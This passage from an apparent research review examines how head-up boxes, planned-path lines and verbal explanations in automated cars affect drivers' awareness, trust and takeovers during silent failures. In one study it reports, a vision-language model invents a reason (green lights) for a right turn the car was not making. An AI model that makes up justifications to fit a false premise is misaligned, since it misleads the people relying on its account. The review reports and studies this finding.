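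A bigger problem is that drivers rated their awareness after each failure, when they already knew whether they had taken over. Drivers who had just caught the car's mistake had more reason to feel aware than those who had just watched it drive into a pedestrian. The takeover may therefore have influenced the rating rather than the reverse, and the analysis would produce much the same numbers either way. Random assignment supports the claim that the boxes raised drivers' ratings of their own awareness, but such ratings can differ from what drivers know.

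The lower ratings for the combined display are similarly ambiguous. The researchers plausibly suspect that showing the boxes and line together overloaded drivers. But the SART questionnaire subtracts demand from the score, so a driver who found the screen busy could have scored lower without missing anything.

The discussion also doesn't match the results on night driving. Drivers rated their awareness a quarter of a point lower at night and caught fewer failures, although their muscles were more likely to tense before a takeover, so they may have been more on edge. The discussion instead describes a "night-time vigilance effect", in which drivers were more aware in the dark because they trusted the car less.

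Projecting the planned path onto the windscreen also improved drivers' responses to silent failures in an experiment by Jung, Labriola and Baek (2023), cited by Wang and colleagues. But the explanatory display tested at SAE Level 3 did not clearly speed up takeovers.

### Trusting a car that is about to crash

Drivers in the Guangzhou experiment always rated their trust after the car had failed without warning. Those whose display showed the car's planned path as a green line had just seen, or could have seen, the line run through a hazard, yet they still trusted the car more than drivers without a display. They may have been rating the whole half-hour, during which the line was mostly right. Or they may have reasoned that a car is safer to supervise when its mistakes are visible, which would be sensible as long as they kept watching.

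Drivers may stop paying attention after the display has shown correct planned paths for many miles. A failure then seems unlikely, and they are tempted to wait for the car to act. A path drawn through a pedestrian should immediately make a driver expect a failure, but only if the driver notices it. A driver who relaxes because of the display and then misses an incorrect path would have been better off without the display.

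Noticing a missing box is itself a difficult vigilance task, because the driver has to look at the road, see a pedestrian and realise that there is no blue rectangle around them. Suppose a car in town passes 40 objects a minute and fails to box one in 100. The driver will see an unboxed object every two and a half minutes. If only one in 1,000 of these objects is in danger of being hit, the driver will meet a dangerous omission about once in 42 hours of driving, after 999 harmless ones. Most people would stop paying attention to missing boxes well before then.

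Drivers may also miss a hazard that has no box because the boxes draw their attention elsewhere. *Inattentional blindness to unexpected hazard in augmented reality head-up display assisted driving* (2023) starts from this concern.

In *Differences in drivers' dependence on AR warning information in urban driving environments*, Huo and Alla (2025) tested what happens when a warning fails to appear. People in a simulated self-driving car at 50 km/h watched for pedestrians who ran into the road 2.5 seconds ahead. In the first experiment, with 52 participants, a flashing warning on the windscreen cut the average time to notice the pedestrian from 1.20 to 0.52 seconds by day and from 1.89 to 0.58 seconds at night. In the time saved, the car travels about 9 metres by day and 18 metres at night.

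In the second experiment, 36 people first watched two drives in which the warning always worked. They then encountered three pedestrians, one of them without a warning. Huo and Alla compared how quickly they noticed that pedestrian with how quickly people who had never had warnings did. Experienced drivers showed little dependence on the warnings, and so did novices at night, but by day novices had relaxed and come to rely on them. This is not strong evidence, because the comparison is between different people in different experiments. Participants had also seen the warning work in only two short videos, and owners who had seen it work for a year might depend on it more.

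### Explanations for each of Endsley's levels

A car can also explain its actions in words. Avetisyan, Ayoub and Zhou (2022), in *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving*, wrote explanations to match perception, comprehension and projection, and tested them online with 340 licensed drivers in the United States. The participants watched six simulated drives of 30 to 45 seconds in which the car did something odd but correct, such as stopping some distance from a green light to let an ambulance through or waiting a long time before joining a busy motorway.

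One group received no explanation. The other six received one of three kinds of explanation, either as text or as text with a synthetic voice reading it aloud. Each kind included everything in the one before. The table shows the wording of each kind for a scene in which the car stops abruptly and a pedestrian then crosses. It also shows the results for all six scenes, compared with no explanation.

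| Explanation | Wording | Awareness | Trust | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | "Running pedestrian detected" | Higher | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Comprehension | Adds "Pedestrian has an intention to cross the street" | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| Projection | Adds "90% risk of hitting a pedestrian" | Higher | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Avetisyan and colleagues measured awareness with three SAGAT-style questions per video, one for each level of awareness, giving a maximum score of 18 over the six scenes. Any explanation raised the score considerably, and which explanation people received, if any, accounted for about a quarter of the variation in their scores. Scores did not differ clearly between the three kinds of explanation. Hearing the explanation as well as reading it helped slightly.

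Part of the gain may come from people reading the answers in the explanations. In the practice scene, the first question was which road user was in front of the car, and the correct answer was a pedestrian. Someone who has just read "pedestrian detected" can answer such a question without looking at the road. The short explanation may have done as well as the longer ones because, once people knew which object mattered, they could work out the rest from the video.

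The effects on trust and workload were small. Among the groups given an explanation, its type accounted for about 3 per cent of the variation in trust and 2 per cent in workload, and the differences came mainly from the text-only groups. Oddly, the longest explanation produced less trust than the middle one, although it contained every word of it, and no more workload than no explanation. Avetisyan and colleagues suggest that the last line was redundant because people had already foreseen the danger at the comprehension stage. The wording of the questionnaire may also have lowered the trust score, because one of the six trust questions asked whether the situation was risky and the longest explanation announced a 90 per cent risk.

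Participants preferred the shorter explanations as text, but were more satisfied with the longest one when a voice also read it aloud. A spoken explanation suits someone whose eyes are busy, though the participants had no other task.

These results concern a car that was behaving correctly, and nobody had to take over. If a driver mistakes a sensible stop for a fault, an explanation that raises trust corrects the mistake. During the silent failures in the Guangzhou experiment, more trust would have been harmful. A good display would raise trust when the car is right and lower it when the car is wrong, but neither experiment measured trust in both conditions, so we don't know whether their displays did this.

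The content of an explanation can also affect how people drive. Avetisyan and colleagues describe an experiment by Koo and colleagues (2015) in which a car braked automatically for an obstacle. Drivers who were told only what the car was doing drove worse, because they tried to take back control without understanding why it had braked. Those who were told both what it was doing and why drove most safely but had the highest workload.

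### Explanations that share the car's mistakes

If a car mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow, an accurate explanation of its behaviour is that the software detected a clear road, even though a pedestrian is there. Any explanation based only on the car's own perception repeats the errors in that perception, so it is least useful in the failures that the driver most needs to catch.

Boxes and lines also show the car's mistakes, but the driver can compare the display with the road. At the motorway exit with the faded line, a projected path would have curved into the wedge and ended at the concrete barrier. A driver who looked up could have seen that this was wrong without knowing anything about lane detection. The message "following lane" would have described what the software was doing just as accurately, but it would have reassured the driver.

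Boxes around detected objects can also mislead operators. In the Tempe crash, a display like the one in Guangzhou would probably have drawn a box around Elaine Herzberg for most of the car's approach. An operator who had learned that a box means the car has detected the object might have relaxed, even though the software was wrong about where she would go. A label that changed with each new classification would have been a clue, but a subtle one at night from 100 metres.

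An explanation can also be wrong when the car is driving correctly. In *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness*, Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024) showed five real driving scenes to a vision-language model, a program that answers questions about pictures. It gave reasonable answers when they asked why the car was making its actual manoeuvres. They then asked about manoeuvres the car was not making. In one scene, the car was going straight on at a junction where a sign prohibited right turns. When they asked why the car was turning right, the model replied that the lights were green.

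Twenty people judged the answers. They rejected 97 of the 100 invented explanations and were unsure about the other three, but they accepted only 78 of the 100 explanations for manoeuvres the car was really making. People therefore seem good at spotting invented explanations, at least under easy conditions. The questionnaire stated the car's actual manoeuvre and asked whether the answer was correct, and a car turning right is easy to tell from one going straight. A driver would find it much harder to notice that a plausible explanation leaves out a cyclist. Later models may be harder to trick into inventing explanations.

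When people do notice an error in an explanation, it also affects how they judge the car. In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman and Kirsh (2024) had 232 people judge simulated drives with accurate or faulty explanations. People rated the car's driving ability lower when its explanations contained errors, even though the driving was identical. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) reports ratings for the same outcomes. Average comfort in relying on the car was 4.59 with accurate explanations, 3.48 with slightly wrong ones and 2.71 with badly wrong ones.

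That reaction is reasonable, since a passenger who hears the car describe the scene wrongly has reason to wonder what else it got wrong. But it creates a problem for carmakers, because an explanation system that often makes visible errors will turn people against a car that drives well. Making the system nearly always right carries a different risk, since people will then trust it until it makes a rare error that nobody notices.

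### Showing doubt and guiding the eyes

One remedy is to show how sure the car is. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) reviews earlier experiments with mixed results. In one, a simple symbol with human features indicated uncertainty and raised both awareness and trust. In another, Helldin and colleagues showed uncertainty as abstract bars, and drivers trusted the automation less but took control sooner. Helldin's result is more encouraging for silent failures, because SAE Level 2 requires a driver who is slightly wary and quick to act.

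Abstract symbols do not show the source of the car's uncertainty, so a driver who sees a bar drop still has to search the whole scene. Augmented reality can show this information on the object itself. In one experiment in the same review, colouring the road scene according to what the car had recognised improved awareness without changing trust or mental load. But showing the car's planned path raised trust, as it did in Guangzhou, and adding the predicted paths of other road users increased mental load.

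Uncertainty displays cannot reveal every failure. Wang and colleagues left confidence scores off their boxes to avoid overloading drivers, but scores would not have helped with the failures they studied, because an object the car has not detected has no box to attach a score to. Software can also be wrong while reporting high confidence. If some kinds of tampering lower its reported confidence and others do not, that might explain why the benefit of explanations seemed to vary by attack in the 2025 poster.

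Shleibik, Sinclair and Haring (2025), in *Saliency-Based Attention Shifting*, propose guiding the driver's eyes to the hazard. A camera in the car would track the driver's gaze. The system would then find the hazard and any nearby objects that affect what the driver should do, and project markers leading from the driver's gaze through those objects to the hazard. Arrows, colour changes and sounds would intensify as the danger grew. The aim is to stop drivers from staring at the first striking thing they see after a takeover request and steering towards it, or overlooking a second hazard beside it.

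If the driver's eyes stopped twice on the way to the hazard, for about a third of a second each time, the car would travel 9 metres during those stops at 50 km/h. The detour may be worth it if the driver then avoids swerving into a cyclist, but not if the driver needed to brake at once. Shleibik and colleagues have not yet built a prototype or tested the idea on drivers.

Their system is meant for hazards that the car detects but cannot identify, such as an unfamiliar object in the road. It assumes that separate software has already detected and located the hazard, so it could not direct the driver's eyes to a pedestrian whom the car had not detected.
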